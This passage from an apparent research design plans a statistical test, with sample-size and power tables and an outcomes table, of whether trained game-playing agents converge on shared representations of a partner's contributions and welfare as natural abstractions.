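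With 29 pairs, the verdict is "reliable" only if all of them agree. A result of 20 to 28 agreeing pairs would be inconclusive, and 19 or fewer would show that agreement is unreliable, meaning below 80 percent. With more pairs, the verdict can be "reliable" despite a few failures. The last three columns give the chance of a "reliable" verdict for different true rates of agreement.

| Pairs | Agents per group | Agreeing pairs needed | True rate 99% | True rate 97% | True rate 95% |
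|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 58 | 29 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 64 | 128 | 62 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 96 | 192 | 92 | over 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.47 |

So 58 agents per group is a minimum, and an experimenter who has the resources should train 128 or more, at least where both facts matter. The claim that all three architectures agree needs no correction for multiple tests, because every comparison has to pass, but a correction would be needed to claim that at least one of many comparisons shows agreement.

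### What the outcomes would mean

The agents might well converge on representations of their partners' contributions but not of their partners' welfare. Theory predicts this where partners ignore their own payoffs, so the result would be only weak evidence against welfare as a natural abstraction. The same result would be more surprising where partners stop giving when they are poor. Before drawing a conclusion, the experimenter would have to check that the agents play nearly as well as possible, since weaker agents may never have learned to track the partner's total.

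The table assumes that the agents pass this check and that any agreement exceeds the agreement between untrained networks.

| Result | What it would say about natural abstraction |
|---|---|
| Agents agree on contributions and welfare in all four conditions, across architectures and algorithms | The strongest support for both concepts, since agents form them even without a use for them. The format of the input could still be responsible, so the result should be repeated in another game. |
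| Agents agree on each fact only where it matters | Both concepts are convergent under particular pressures. How natural they are depends on how common those pressures are. |
| Agents agree on contributions but not on welfare, even where welfare matters | Contribution history is a good candidate for a natural abstraction. Welfare is not, at least in this game, because capable agents can meet the same need in different ways. |
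| Agents agree on welfare but not on contributions where both matter | Welfare is the better candidate. Agents may keep different summaries of a partner's strategy. |
| Welfare probes transfer, but no better than probes for similar quantities | Agents share a record of events. There is no evidence of a shared concept of welfare. |
| Agents agree within an architecture or algorithm but not across them | The code depends on how people build or train the agents, which counts against a natural abstraction. |
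| Probes transfer, but writing one agent's memory into another has no effect | Agents hold the same information but may use it differently. This supports a shared description of the partner more than a shared role for it in decisions. |
| Each agent's own probe works where the fact matters, but no measure finds agreement between agents | Strong evidence against a shared code in this game, provided the measures passed the tests with known answers. |
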